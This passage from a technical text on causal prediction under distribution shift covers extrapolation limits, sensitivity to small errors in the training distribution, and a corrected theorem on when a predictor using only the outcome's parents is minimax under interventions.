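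Flexible methods have a harder task, even when the formal support condition holds. The support of a standard normal distribution is the whole line, but of 10,000 draws, about 13 exceed 3 and most likely none exceeds 4. A method that makes no assumption about the shape of f_S therefore has almost no information about it at x1 = 4. Christiansen and colleagues make the same point about finite data, and propose a method for a single covariate with a hidden confounder and an instrument. Their method fits a smooth curve within an interval and continues it as a straight line outside. In their simulations, this restriction also improved predictions near the edge of the data.

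Small errors in the training distribution can also matter. Visentin and Cheridito give an example in which X is either ε or −ε with equal probability, and Y is 1 or −1 according to the sign of X. X predicts Y perfectly for any positive ε, but at ε = 0 it is constant and the best possible squared error is 1, even though the data are almost the same as for a tiny ε. An artificial dataset can therefore look close to the real one and still give a poor parent predictor.

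A predictor can be stable under intervention without being accurate. In one test, regressions on the outcomes' parents were fitted to 10,000 artificial cases from different generative models. All of the regressions were robust to interventions, but those fitted to data from models that ignored the causal graph had significantly larger worst-case errors than those fitted to data from a model that respected it.

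### The corrected theorem

Let S be a set of covariates, N the remaining ones and 𝒫 the test family. Assume the following:

1. Y has a specified distribution at every value x_S that S can take in the family, and this is its conditional distribution given S under every member of 𝒫. When S is the set of parents, this holds if no intervention changes the outcome's equation or the distribution of its noise, the noise is always independent of the parents, and no causal cycle passes through Y.
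2. For every Q in 𝒫, the family also contains a distribution P under which S and Y have the same joint distribution as under Q, and N gives no information about Y beyond what S gives. The decoupled distribution is one such P.
3. The loss is squared error, Y has finite variance under each member of 𝒫, and f_S(x_S) is the mean of the specified distribution at every x_S.
4. The average of Var(Y | X_S) has a finite supremum, V, over 𝒫.

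Then f_S has worst-case risk V, and no measurable predictor has a smaller one.

f_S is the only minimax predictor if 𝒫 also contains every intervention that sets all the covariates to constants, and Var(Y | x_S) is the same for all x_S. Without equal variances, other predictors may tie with it.

Unlimited training data determine f_S, up to differences that have probability zero at test time, if Y has the specified distribution given S in training too and one of these conditions holds:

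- every set of values of S with probability zero in training has probability zero under every member of 𝒫;
- f_S is continuous, and S stays within its training support;
- f_S belongs to a known class in which any two functions that agree on the training support agree everywhere.

With limited data, a fitted predictor that uses only S has a worst-case risk of at most V plus the largest value of Δ(x_S)² that the interventions can reach.
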